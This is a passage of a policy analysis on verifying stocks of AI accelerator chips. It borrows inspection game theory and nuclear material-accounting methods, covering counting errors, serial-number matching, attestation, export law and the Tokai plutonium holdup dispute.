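Let p be the probability of an inspection in period 1. The inspectee's expected payoff is p from waiting and (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p from violating at once. The inspector makes these equal by setting p to 1/3, which gives the inspectee 1/3 either way. By the same reasoning, the inspectee violates in period 1 with probability 1/3. The inspectee then gets away with a violation four times in nine, is caught once in nine, and behaves legally the other four times.

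Longer games reduce to shorter ones. After each period one fewer remains, with either the same number of inspections or one fewer, so the same calculation works backwards from the end. With these payoffs, the value to the inspectee is:

value = C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For two periods and one inspection, the formula gives 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. The table applies it to a year of 12 monthly periods.

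| Inspections in the year | Value to the inspectee | Chance of an inspection in month 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 22% |
| 6 | 0.18 | 41% |
| 9 | 0.01 | 49% |

With nine inspections for twelve months, the inspector still visits in the first month only about half the time, because inspections held in reserve deter diversion. The inspectee's expected gain is positive unless there is an inspection for every period, because a patient inspectee can wait until the inspections run out.

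A fixed, visible allowance is therefore a weakness. Suppose the inspector in the two-period game tossed a fair coin in each period to decide whether to visit. The average number of inspections would still be one, but a violation would now have an expected payoff of zero in either period. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) suggests a related extension, in which a treaty sets an overall inspection frequency and uses a public randomisation device. But the inspectorate could not know in advance how many visits it would have to pay for.

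### How long until somebody notices?

Dresher's game is a good model for a forbidden missile test, or for a prohibited training run on chips that never leave their racks. It is less suitable for missing stock, because a stolen chip is still missing at the next count, so the important quantity is how long the loss goes unnoticed.

*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) extends an earlier model by Diamond to imperfect inspections. It assumes that the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the delay between a theft and its detection. Suppose that inspections are perfect, so an inventory always reveals a loss, and that the inspector can hold one inventory during the year in addition to the annual one. If everyone knows that the extra inventory is on 1 July, a thief can have six months before detection. Choosing the date at random in the best way reduces the average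 delay to 1/e of a year, or about 4.4 months. The inspector does this by picking a date in the first 63 percent of the year, with later dates in that span more likely.

In other models, detection is useful only up to a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) calls this the critical time, the longest that a violation can continue before the agreement fails in its purpose. It counts a violation as deterred if the inspectee expects to gain less from it than from complying. For plutonium, the critical time depends on how quickly a state could make a bomb. For chips, it could be the time a prohibited training run would take on the missing chips. For 10,000 H100s, at the efficiency assumed earlier, that would be about three days.

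### Announcing the strategy

In the models, an inspector does better by announcing the probability of an inspection and hiding only the outcome of each random draw than by keeping both secret. In 1966 the game theorist Michael Maschler analysed an inspector who publicly commits to a probability of inspection and then uses something like a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect. Von Stengel extends this analysis to several violations.

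The advantage depends on a change in the payoffs. In Dresher's game, whatever one side loses the other gains, but in reality a detected violation is bad for both sides, since it means the agreement has failed. Suppose the inspector loses half as much from a detected violation as from an undetected one. Without an announcement, the inspectee in the two-period game violates 78 percent of the time, and the inspector's expected loss is 0.67.

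If the inspector commits to the same 1/3 chance of an early visit, the inspectee has nothing to gain by violating in the first period and behaves legally. The commitment deters only while inspections remain, so a violation now occurs only if the inspector has already used the inspection, which happens a third of the time. The inspector's expected loss falls to 0.33, and the inspectee's expected gain is still 1/3. The commitment has to be credible, because an inspector who expects legal behaviour would rather save the visit.

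Announcing a statistical test works similarly. According to Avenhaus and Zamir, a test slightly stricter than the equilibrium one makes the operator strictly prefer legal behaviour. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992), Avenhaus and Okada worked out how an inspector should choose the announced test. If time doesn't matter, only the overall probabilities of a false alarm and a missed diversion matter. If both sides care about time and the game has no fixed end, the inspector should compare tests by their average run lengths, the average number of periods before an alarm with and without a diversion. Engineers use the same measure to compare versions of Page's test.

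### Do the assumptions fit a state with chips?

Most of these models assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, pointed out that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Those consequences depend on world opinion and on the injured country's political and military response, none of which inspectors control. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, separate technical parameters, such as detection probabilities, from political ones. Only the technical parameters matter if the inspector assumes that a diversion will occur and tries to detect it quickly. The row-sum result does not depend on political payoffs either, but any claim that a chip agreement would deter cheating depends on them.

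The models also treat the state as a single rational planner. In practice, a warehouse worker may steal accelerators whenever there is an opportunity, without calculating row sums, and one ministry may cheat without telling another. This has little effect on the test on the total, because its detection probability is the same however a given diversion is split across periods. It matters more for deterrence, since a penalty on the state may not deter the person who takes the chips.

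Dresher's game assumes no false alarms. That assumption is reasonable if an inspector finds an undeclared server and reads its serial numbers, but less reasonable if the inspector finds a gap in the records that might be a clerical error. Investigating that gap could stop work at a data centre and embarrass the inspectorate, so Avenhaus and Zamir's payoffs are more realistic in that case.

The assumption of a fixed total, M, fits chips worst. Avenhaus and Zamir call M a critical mass, meaning that a smaller amount is worthless to the diverter and a larger one is no more useful. That is a fair simplification for a first bomb. A large training run also needs many chips at once, but a state can use even a few dozen immediately for smaller jobs, and every additional chip is useful.

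von Stengel's version can represent this difference, because each successful violation can have its own reward. Take four periods, one inspection and two planned thefts worth 1 in total, with a penalty for each equal to the reward it would have brought. If only the second theft has any value, as when it completes a bomb, the game is worth 0.4 to the thief. If the two are equally valuable, it is worth 0.5, and if all the value is in the first, 0.6. The inspector's best strategy is the same in all three cases and does not require knowing whether an earlier theft succeeded.

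Those rewards depend on the order of the thefts, but a chip loses value with the calendar, whether or not anyone has stolen one before. The two-period game can include this. If a theft in the second period is worth only half as much, with the same penalty of 1, the inspector should visit in the first period 40 percent of the time instead of 33. The value to the thief falls from 0.33 to 0.20, because waiting for the inspector to leave is now expensive. (Both sets of figures are illustrative.)

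A state diverting chips would therefore have good reason to take many of them early, when the annual total is slowest to reveal a loss. An inspectorate could still test the annual total, because that test's guarantee holds however the state splits the diversion, and also run Page's test during the year to detect losses sooner. The two tests would share the permitted false alarms. The diverter's formula does not carry over directly to chips, because its row sums come from measurement error and a perfect count has no such error.

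## What replaces measurement error when every chip has a serial number?

If inspectors' counts of a data centre's chips and the operator's records were both perfect, one missing chip would justify an alarm and an honest operator would never set one off. Shoman likewise notes that detecting a loss would be trivial if staff knew exactly how much material they had. This is the reason for the US Department of Energy's rule that the MUF of an item area should be zero. But in an account of a million chips, some mistakes are practically certain, so an inspectorate needs to know how many to expect.

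### Why the account would not close

The table lists eight ways in which a chip balance could show a false gap or hide a real one.

| Source | Effect on the balance | Independent or shared? | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed or double count | A miss looks like a loss, and a double count can hide one | Independent for a smudged label, shared for a skipped rack | Count twice, by different methods |
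| Misread or duplicated serial number | A listed chip seems lost and an unknown one appears; a duplicate can make two chips look like one | Independent for typing errors, shared for a faulty batch of labels | Scan codes that include a check digit |
| Chip moved to another board | The board's number stays on the books but now belongs to a different chip | Usually independent, shared if a repairer rebuilds many boards | Record the chip's own identifier alongside the board's |
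| Wrong model | A loss of one model and a surplus of another | Shared across a delivery | Read the model from the chip, not the invoice |
| Transfer recorded in different periods | A loss or surplus that reverses in the next period | Shared across a shipment | Set one cut-off time and list goods in transit |
| Unrecorded scrapping | A loss that never reverses | Shared where staff habitually skip the form | Issue a replacement only in exchange for the dead chip |
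| Undeclared opening stock | No gap while the chips stay hidden, a surplus if they surface | Shared by everything an owner left out | Compare declarations with makers' sales records |
| Deliberate false entry | Usually no gap at all | Shared, because one person plans the entries | Compare with records that the diverter does not control |

Measurement errors scatter on both sides of zero, but missed scans and unrecorded scrapping look like losses. An honest operator's chip account would therefore usually come out short, and inspectors would have to compare the shortfall with the number expected from such mistakes rather than with zero.

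Undeclared opening stock could be far larger than any counting error. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, analysts estimate that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022, and Huawei allegedly obtained over two million chips from TSMC through front companies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects a census of existing chips to achieve high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of them and already keep records for export control. It considers perfect coverage very difficult, partly because a government could press its companies to falsify those records. A standard deviation describes this kind of uncertainty poorly, so inspectors would do better to state a range for the undeclared stock and report it separately from the inventory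 difference for declared chips.

Deliberately false entries don't fit a probability model either, because the diverter chooses them to make the account balance. The models below apply only to honest mistakes.

### Independent mistakes and a shared rate

Suppose N chips are present and a count has a probability p of missing each one. If the misses are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution:

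mean = Np

variance = Np(1 − p)

When p is small, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer. Its variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number of mistakes.

Suppose a country has 1,320,000 chips on the books and the count has a miss rate of 0.1 percent. If every chip is there, the count will miss about 1,320 of them, with a standard deviation of 36.

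But the miss rate may differ from one inventory to the next. A contractor may hire inexperienced staff, or a new server design may put the label where scanners can't read it. If p has an average of p₀ and a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the number missed is approximately:

Np₀ + N²τ²

This has the same form as the nuclear formula for random and systematic error. If τ is 0.03 percentage points, the shared part has a standard deviation of 396 chips, and adding the independent part raises the total only to 398. The beta-binomial and negative binomial distributions are standard ways to describe counts with a varying rate.

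Mistakes can also come in groups. If staff miss whole servers of eight chips, the same 1,320 missed chips come from only 165 separate mistakes, and the standard deviation rises to 103. The table shows approximate alarm lines for each case at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| How the count misses chips | Standard deviation | Alarm line | Is a gap of 1,400 suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, at a known rate | 36 | 1,380 | Yes |
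| In servers of 8, at a known rate | 103 | 1,490 | No |
| In racks of 72, at a known rate | 308 | 1,830 | No |
| One at a time, at a rate uncertain by 0.03 points | 398 | 1,970 | No |

A gap of 1,400 chips is 80 more than expected, which is 2.2 standard deviations in the first row but 0.2 in the last. By the 3.29-sigma rule, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would be about 120 chips if they knew the miss rate exactly, and about 1,310 if they did not. An inspectorate that wrongly assumed that mistakes were independent would accuse many honest countries.

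With these figures, the two parts of the variance are equal at about 11,000 chips. The simple Poisson model may be good enough for a small data centre, but for a whole country the shared rate accounts for almost all the uncertainty.

Inspectors could estimate the miss rate by having staff scan 10,000 chips already known to be present. They would expect about ten misses, give or take three, which might explain an uncertainty of 0.03 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.003 points would take a trial with a million chips. Counting everything twice by different methods would be cheaper, for example by scanning labels and having each server report its chips over the network. If each method missed 0.1 percent independently, both together would miss about one chip in the whole country. In practice, both methods would miss unplugged servers in a locked storeroom.

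### Matching lists instead of totals

All of this assumes that inspectors compare only totals. Serial numbers allow them to compare the list in the books with the list of what they found, and the total gap is then:

listed chips not found − found chips not listed

The data centre in the first section expected 11,650 chips and had 11,646. Suppose a comparison of the lists shows 31 missing serial numbers and 27 unexpected ones. In 18 cases a missing number and an unexpected one differ by a single character, so somebody probably misread a label. In another seven, the maker's repair records show that a new module replaced an old one. Six missing numbers and two unexpected ones remain. Three of the six turn up at a repair firm, which leaves three chips that nobody can explain. The two unexpected chips are on another data centre's list, so that site has some explaining to do as well. (The example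 is invented.)

A comparison of totals would have shown only that four chips were missing. If the operator had sold 27 new accelerators and put 27 unregistered ones of the same model in their place, the total would not have changed, but comparing the lists would have shown 27 missing and 27 surplus.

Lists also let staff go back and look for particular chips, which is impossible with a missing gram of plutonium. Suppose each repeat search for the 1,400 chips in the national gap misses 5 percent of the remaining chips that are really there. If all 1,400 are there, about 70 will still be unaccounted for after the second search and three or four after the third. If 80 are gone, about 146 will still be unaccounted for after the second search and 83 after the third. Repeated searching can separate these two explanations, which looked alike in the totals, because nobody will find the stolen chips.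 This works only if each search has a fresh chance of finding chips that earlier searches missed, so someone has to open the locked storerooms.

At a nuclear plant, the stock that staff found becomes the next opening stock, so a MUF appears once and is not carried forward. A chip register should instead keep a missing serial number listed as not located until someone finds the chip or proves what happened to it. Otherwise a chip that disappeared one year could be registered the next year as new, with no history.

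Matching serial numbers is only useful if the list of chips found is compiled independently of the register. An operator could simply copy the register, and the match would be perfect. With a million chips, an exact match at the first attempt would be a reason to check how the operator did the count.

### Page's test for counts

Even after the searches, some serial numbers will remain unexplained each month. Page's test works on these counts with the same formula as before, but y is now the number of chips that went missing in the month and remain unexplained, and the alarm comes when P reaches h. The settings have to change, because a count of three or four a month is not close enough to a normal distribution. If an honest site averages λ₀ such chips a month, and inspectors want to detect an increase to λ₁, the ratio test between two Poisson distributions gives the allowance:

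k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

For a site that averages four a month, with a target of eight, k is 4/0.69, or 5.8. Rounding k to 6 keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers. Monthly counts of 5, 3, 7, 9 and 8 would then give totals of 0, 0, 1, 4 and 6. With h set at 6, the fifth month triggers the alarm.

This setting would cause a false alarm in about 3 percent of years. Setting h at 5 would raise that to between 6 and 7 percent, and no value of h gives a rate in between because the totals are whole numbers. If somebody started taking four chips a month, the test would raise an alarm after about 3.6 months on average. Testing each month separately, with an alarm at 11 unexplained chips, would have a similar false-alarm rate but take about 5.4 months to detect the same theft.

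The test is very sensitive to the assumed rate of honest mistakes. If the site's true average were five a month instead of four, the yearly false-alarm rate would rise from 3 percent to about 22 percent. Inspectors would need a separate λ₀ for each type of site, and would have to revise it when a site changed its scanners or its repair contractor. As with nuclear error estimates, they should be slow to raise it after an alarm. (All the rates in this example are illustrative.)

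### How a chip proves which chip it is

A data-centre accelerator has several identifiers. The maker prints a serial number on the board and stores the same number in the board's memory, where management software can read it. The processor has its own unique number, which is not printed on any label. In the H100 and its successors, Nvidia also burns a private cryptographic key into the processor during manufacture.

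Printed labels are easy to copy. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had already shipped the real servers, so they showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. They also allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The replicas would have passed an inspection that only matched serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works, examining labels for tampering, and comparing the credentials of everyone present with a list submitted beforehand.

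Serial numbers that software reports are a little better, since a replica would need working electronics. But the operator controls the computer that passes them on and could program it to report any number.

The private key is much harder to copy. In a procedure called attestation, an inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a certificate from the maker. A recorded answer is useless because the random number changes every time. To fake attestation, a diverter would have to extract the key from the silicon or obtain a false certificate.

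Attestation still does not show where the chip is. The server in front of the inspector could forward the request to a real chip in another country and return the signed reply. A broken or unplugged chip can't sign anything, so accounting for scrapped and stored chips would still depend on labels and physical examination. Repairs can also separate a serial number from its key, since the serial number belongs to the board and the key belongs to the processor. A register that recorded both would show when a processor had moved to another board, but not whether the move was legitimate.

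A determined state with the chip in its own laboratory could probably defeat any identifier. Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces, and that absolute protection is the wrong standard. This seems right for chip accounting, because inspectors don't have to make copying impossible if they are likely to find signs of it when they examine a copied chip.

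### Using delay to check location

Avellar and Grunewald combine attestation with timing. Trusted "landmark" servers send questions to a chip and measure how long the signed replies take. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server.

CSIS reports critics' objection that operators could deceive location checks with virtual private networks, proxies or artificial delays. This objection is serious for checks that rely on a network address, but much weaker for timed attestation, because a relay or a delay can only make a chip look further away than it is. A diverter could therefore cast doubt on a chip that is where it should be, but could not make a distant chip seem nearby without that chip's key.

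The critics' other objection, that a chip's silence does not prove diversion, is harder to answer. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons. In the count models, silence is a shared error, since powering down one hall can remove thousands of chips from the count together. Avellar and Grunewald also note that the method provides little information about chips in transit or in warehouses. It would provide good early warnings between inventories, but it could not replace the inventories.

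The firmware and landmark servers cost little compared with the value of the chips. CSIS estimates less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers.

### What the law requires

The US government currently collects more information about shipments of chips than about stocks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, holds the quantities and end users listed on licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today, and that the general recordkeeping rules do not cover inventory logs. BIS requires such logs, with reports twice a year, from data centres that it has approved as "validated end users". Those sites come closest to having records of both shipments and stocks, which a material balance needs.

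Other rules also depend on shipments. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allowed certain chip exports to China and Macau only if they came to no more than half of what the seller shipped to customers for use in the United States. Applying that limit doesn't require knowing how many chips remain in any location. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that a rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. This should give BIS better figures for receipts in those countries.

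The missing stock figures have become a political problem. At hearings in the first week of December 2026, members of Congress asked Nvidia's chief executive how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain them. McGuire writes that the testimony did not include a number, and that investigators now have to find out how many chips went to which data centres.

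The main bill on tracking is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The original version would have required location verification within 180 days, but the revised version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations and signals from the chip as other options. The Commerce Department would choose among these, so it could satisfy the law with regular stocktaking alone. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that owners could move incriminating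 equipment before the auditors arrived. The department could solve this by making the visits unpredictable.

The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

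The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that it would be part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. On 3 December, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) reported that location trackers were still under consideration. One advocate of the measures estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the pending chip bills would pass.

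Even if it passes, the act would not create a national register, because it covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis proposed a broader system, with registration at manufacture and a report of every transfer. It considered registration easy, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market. Tracking transfers was harder, since the United States had no precedent for making two foreign organisations report a sale between themselves. The US government could threaten to cut them off from American supplies, but the group expected allies to object.

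An international agreement would also require China to trust identifiers that an American company issues. According to CSIS, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could be located or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor.

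## What happens to stock that cannot be measured or counted?

A serial number is useful only if somebody can reach the chip and read it. Chips in a sealed crate or a locked storeroom are in the records, but inventory staff may never see them. Nuclear plants have a similar problem with holdup, the material left inside process equipment at stocktaking. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 70 kg of plutonium built up this way in less than six years.

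### Powder in the glove boxes

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility started up in October 1988. Its operator, the government-funded Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxide powders. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New TRU Fuel Fabrication Facilities* (Durst, Ehinger and colleagues, 2007) describes a highly automated line inside glove boxes, which are sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls so that technicians can reach in safely. IAEA inspectors visited every month.

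Fine powder settles on floors, in cracks and inside machines. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, the designers expected about 1.5 kg of plutonium to stick in each of the 17 glove boxes, or some 25 kg in all. An inspection in 1990 found 20 kg. By May 1994, three boxes held 43 kg and the other fourteen held about 29 kg in total. Staff cleaned the boxes twice a year, but the powder built up faster than they could remove it. In *A Measurement Method of Holdup in Glove Boxes of the PFPF*, PNC specialists Takahashi, Seya and Hirata (1990) wrote that a complete clean-out was impractical because the machines in the boxes were hard to overhaul.

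PNC and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States therefore built a counter to measure the powder where it lay. *Holdup Counters for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (Abedin-Zadeh, Miller and colleagues, 1990) describes the method. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release several neutrons at almost the same moment. Operators place a slab of neutron detectors on each side of a glove box, count the neutrons that arrive together, and move the slabs with a lifter until they have covered the whole box. They then convert the count into grams of plutonium.

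The conversion is imprecise because the count depends on where in the box the powder lies, and because neutrons also arrive from neighbouring boxes. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) gives the official error as 10 percent but adds that some engineers thought it could be 15. (The article confuses the fuel plant with the separate Tokai reprocessing plant, which had a discrepancy of its own.) The higher figure is the one in the fullest critical account, by Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

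### Why the IAEA could not exclude a loss of 8 kg

By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Suppose the counters also measured 69 kg of powder in the boxes, which would seem to explain the whole gap. A standard deviation of 15 percent on that measurement is 0.15 × 69, or 10.4 kg. At 95 percent confidence, inspectors could rule out only losses larger than 1.645 × 10.4, or 17 kg, which is more than two significant quantities.

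The published accounts do not explain exactly what the 10 or 15 percent means, and the answer depends on it:

| Assumption about the error | Standard deviation (kg) | Smallest loss that inspectors could exclude (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% is one standard deviation, shared by all boxes | 10.4 | 17.0 |
| 10% is one standard deviation, shared by all boxes | 6.9 | 11.4 |
| 15% is two standard deviations, shared by all boxes | 5.2 | 8.5 |
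| 10% is two standard deviations, shared by all boxes | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 15% is one standard deviation, independent in each box | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Only the last two assumptions would have let the IAEA exclude a loss of 8 kg. The last is unlikely to hold, because Lyman attributes much of the uncertainty to measurement biases, and boxes measured with the same counter would share at least some of them.

The counter would have been accurate enough for the plant as designed. With a measurement error of 15 percent, inspectors can rule out a loss of 8 kg as long as the boxes hold less than about 32 kg, and the designers expected them to hold 25 kg. As powder accumulated in the boxes, the IAEA became unable to rule out a loss of that size, although the counter was as accurate as before.

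### The dispute

According to Kuperman and colleagues, the IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the boxes, remove the powder and analyse it in a laboratory. PNC resisted, and the two sides were still arguing when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the matter public on 9 May 1994 by releasing a letter that asked the US Secretary of State to press for the plant's closure until PNC had cleaned it out. Excerpts from the letter appear in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), a North Korean protest that the agency circulated to its members. The institute put the gap at about nine significant quantities, or 10 percent of the plutonium the plant handled in a year. It also wrote that the IAEA had recently told Japan that the holdup exceeded the agency's limits and made a clean-out necessary.

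A spokesman for Japan's Foreign Ministry responded the next day, telling reporters, "This plutonium is not 'missing' at all." Yukiya Amano, then a ministry official and later the head of the IAEA, said that Japan had told the agency everything. Officials pointed out that inspectors had verified the amounts in April, but admitted that they had not volunteered the information to the public.

The source for the IAEA's position in the protest is North Korea, which was hostile to the agency and itself suspected of diverting plutonium. North Korea complained that the agency had issued a press release saying it already knew about the holdup and had it under safeguards, and called this a double standard.

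Jinzaburo Takagi, a Japanese physicist and prominent critic of nuclear power, doubted that any plutonium had left the plant. He worried that other countries could suspect a diversion if the IAEA could not establish where the plutonium was. His view fits the measurements best. The detectors measured roughly 70 kg in the boxes, so there was no reason to think that nine bombs' worth had vanished, but the measurements could not rule out that one bomb's worth was missing.

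After the disclosure, PNC agreed to shut the plant, recover the powder and replace the old glove boxes with ones that would trap less of it. Kuperman and colleagues report that this cost $100 million. In June 1996 PNC also introduced an improved counter, designed to reduce the errors caused by the powder's position and by neighbouring boxes. Tests confirmed that it was accurate to within 10 percent. In November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure, PNC announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

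That result largely supports the Japanese account, because it implies the clean-out had found at least about 59 kg. Kuperman and colleagues object that the remainder was still at least one significant quantity. But the error in measuring the remainder matters more than its size. If the new counter measured 10 kg of powder with a standard deviation of 10 percent, inspectors could rule out any loss above about 1.6 kg.

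### Holdup in the balance equation

Suppose a plant measures everything perfectly except its holdup, which it does not measure at all. It starts the year with a visible stock V₀ and holdup H₀, receives R, ships S and loses L to a thief. What is left at the end of the year is:

V₁ + H₁ = V₀ + H₀ + R − S − L

The staff see only the V terms, so they calculate MUF as V₀ + R − S − V₁. Substituting the first equation gives:

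MUF = (H₁ − H₀) + L

If holdup stays constant, the first term is zero and MUF equals the true loss, however much material is stuck. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In Situ Assay of Plutonium Residual Holdup* (1984) makes the same point in its guidance to plants. Measuring constant holdup badly also does little harm, because an error shared by the opening and closing stocks cancels out.

Growing holdup (material stuck in the equipment) looks like theft in a material balance. At Tokai, holdup grew by about 50 kg in four years, so a balance that left it out would have shown a "loss" of about 12 kg a year. If inspectors come to expect that loss, someone could steal 4 kg in a year when only 8 kg sticks to the equipment, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) would still be the expected 12 kg.

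Shrinking holdup can hide a theft even better. If staff recover 12 kg from old equipment and somebody takes 8 kg of it, the books show a gain of 4 kg, which is unlikely to raise suspicion of theft. Gains of this size do occur. CNIC's *Data*, which Japan's Citizens' Nuclear Information Center obtained through a member of parliament, lists a gain of 11.8 kg at the country's plutonium fuel fabrication facility in 2004. Most of the gain was old material stuck in glove boxes, which the operator added to the account after suitable instruments became available.

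An estimate of holdup can also be wrong by far more than 15 percent. When a plutonium fuel plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg remained in the glove boxes. Kuperman and colleagues report that workers dismantling them in 2009 had already collected 22 kg and that the French Atomic Energy Commission expected as much as 39. (They call this an underestimate of almost five significant quantities, but 31 kg is just under four.)

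The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore recommends using a holdup measurement in the balance only if its error is small enough for the plant to stay within its limit. Otherwise, staff should use the measurements to find the largest deposits, recover them, and measure what is left. *Development and Implementation of GloveBox Cleanout Assistance Tool (BCAT)* (Nakamura, Nakamichi and colleagues, 2017) reports that at another Tokai plant, which converts plutonium solution to powder, the measurement uncertainty was about ten times smaller once the powder was in a container. The tool uses neutron readings from 57 points around the room to calculate where the powder is. A survey takes about five hours, and an early one revealed unexpected droplets from a pipe.

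### Chips that miss the count

The same equation applies to chips if H is the number recorded but not counted. If an operator's uncounted stock falls by 500 while thieves take 400 chips, the balance shows a surplus of 100.

On average, the size of such a stock equals the number of chips that enter each day times the number of days they stay. The table applies this to an illustrative operator that owns 100,000 accelerators. Each year it buys 24,000, sends 5,000 for repair and retires 4,000. The costs assume $100 per hour of labour and exclude travel.

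| Where the chips are | Assumption | Number | How to count them | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | 10 days | 660 | Open the servers, or check the seals and wait | $13 |
| Customs | 5 days | 330 | Open the servers with customs officers present | $13 |
| Warehouse | 30 days | 1,970 | Open the servers once, then seal them | $13 |
| Repair pool | 6 weeks | 580 | Scan the boards on the workbench | $1 |
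| Spares | 2% of the stock | 2,000 | Scan the trays | $1 |
| Racks switched off | 40 racks of 72 | 2,880 | Switch them on, or open them | $6 |
| Retired boards | 3 months | 1,000 | Remove the cooler and examine the processor | $25 |

The total is about 9,400 chips, or 9 percent of the operator's stock. Checking all of them would cost a little over $80,000. That is less than the price of three chips, based on Scher and colleagues' 2025 figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The clean-out at Tokai cost about $1.7 million per kilogram located, although that also paid for new equipment.

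Gaining access is harder than paying for the count. The repair contractor may be in another country, the warehouse may belong to a distributor that is not party to any agreement, and a customs authority may not want foreign inspectors opening crates. Switched-off racks are usually easier to check, because the operator controls them and can restart them so that the chips can be authenticated electronically. Restarting them may be impossible if the hall has no spare power or cooling.

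Stored chips differ from holdup once inspectors have access. PNC could not find out how much plutonium was in its own boxes without taking them apart, but a warehouse manager can count 2,000 chips exactly. If inspectors then seal the crates, the count stays valid as long as the seals are intact. An honest operator can therefore always settle a question about stored chips, so a refusal to open a storeroom should worry inspectors more than a poor measurement would.

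Before anyone opens the door, however, inspectors know less about the chips than they did about the powder. The counter at Tokai showed that most of the plutonium was there, but a locked room with 2,000 declared chips could contain any number from zero to 2,000. Spare chips are also much easier to steal than powder stuck in a machine, since they are already in boxes and no running job will fail if they disappear.

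### Keeping the uncounted stock small

Retired chips need the strictest rule, because an operator could report working chips as broken and then sell them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts a broken chip as working until its destruction is certified. This also gives an operator with a limited total a reason to destroy dead chips quickly. But the rule overstates the operator's computing power. With 1,000 dead boards among 100,000 chips, an inspector who compares declared jobs with total capacity would find about 1 percent of the capacity unexplained. The inspector would need a separate list of the dead boards to allow for it.

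The certificate has to cover the processor as well as the board. A technician can remove a working processor, solder it to another board and send the empty board to the shredder with its serial number intact. Before destruction, an inspector should try to read the processor's identifier electronically and, if that fails, remove the cooler and check that the right processor is there. The inspector should then watch the shredding, since someone could still swap in a dummy on the way.

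Time limits reduce the other stocks in proportion. If repairs took three weeks instead of six, the repair pool in the example would shrink from 580 chips to 290. The same arithmetic can set limits on spares. If 580 chips are away for repair on average and failures are independent, about 650 spares would nearly always be enough to replace them. An operator that keeps 2,000 should have to explain why, though it may have a good reason, such as a chip model that tends to fail in batches.

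An agreement could also cap the share of chips that nobody has seen since the last inventory, much as the IAEA limited holdup at Tokai. If an operator exceeded the cap, inspectors would open the largest stores first and continue until that share was back below the cap. The agreement would need to give them that right in advance, because PNC kept its plant running while it argued with the IAEA about opening the boxes.

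## What do differences between senders' and receivers' records reveal?

An inspector who cannot open a storeroom may still be able to compare the sender's and receiver's records. When nuclear material moves between plants, the sender records how much left and the receiver how much arrived. The shipper-receiver difference is the sender's figure minus the receiver's. It covers the journey between the plants, which neither plant's own balance does.

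### Two measurements of one consignment

Suppose a plant ships a container that it measures at 10.00 kg of plutonium, and the receiver measures 9.93 kg. Both figures contain errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is:

σ_D = √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

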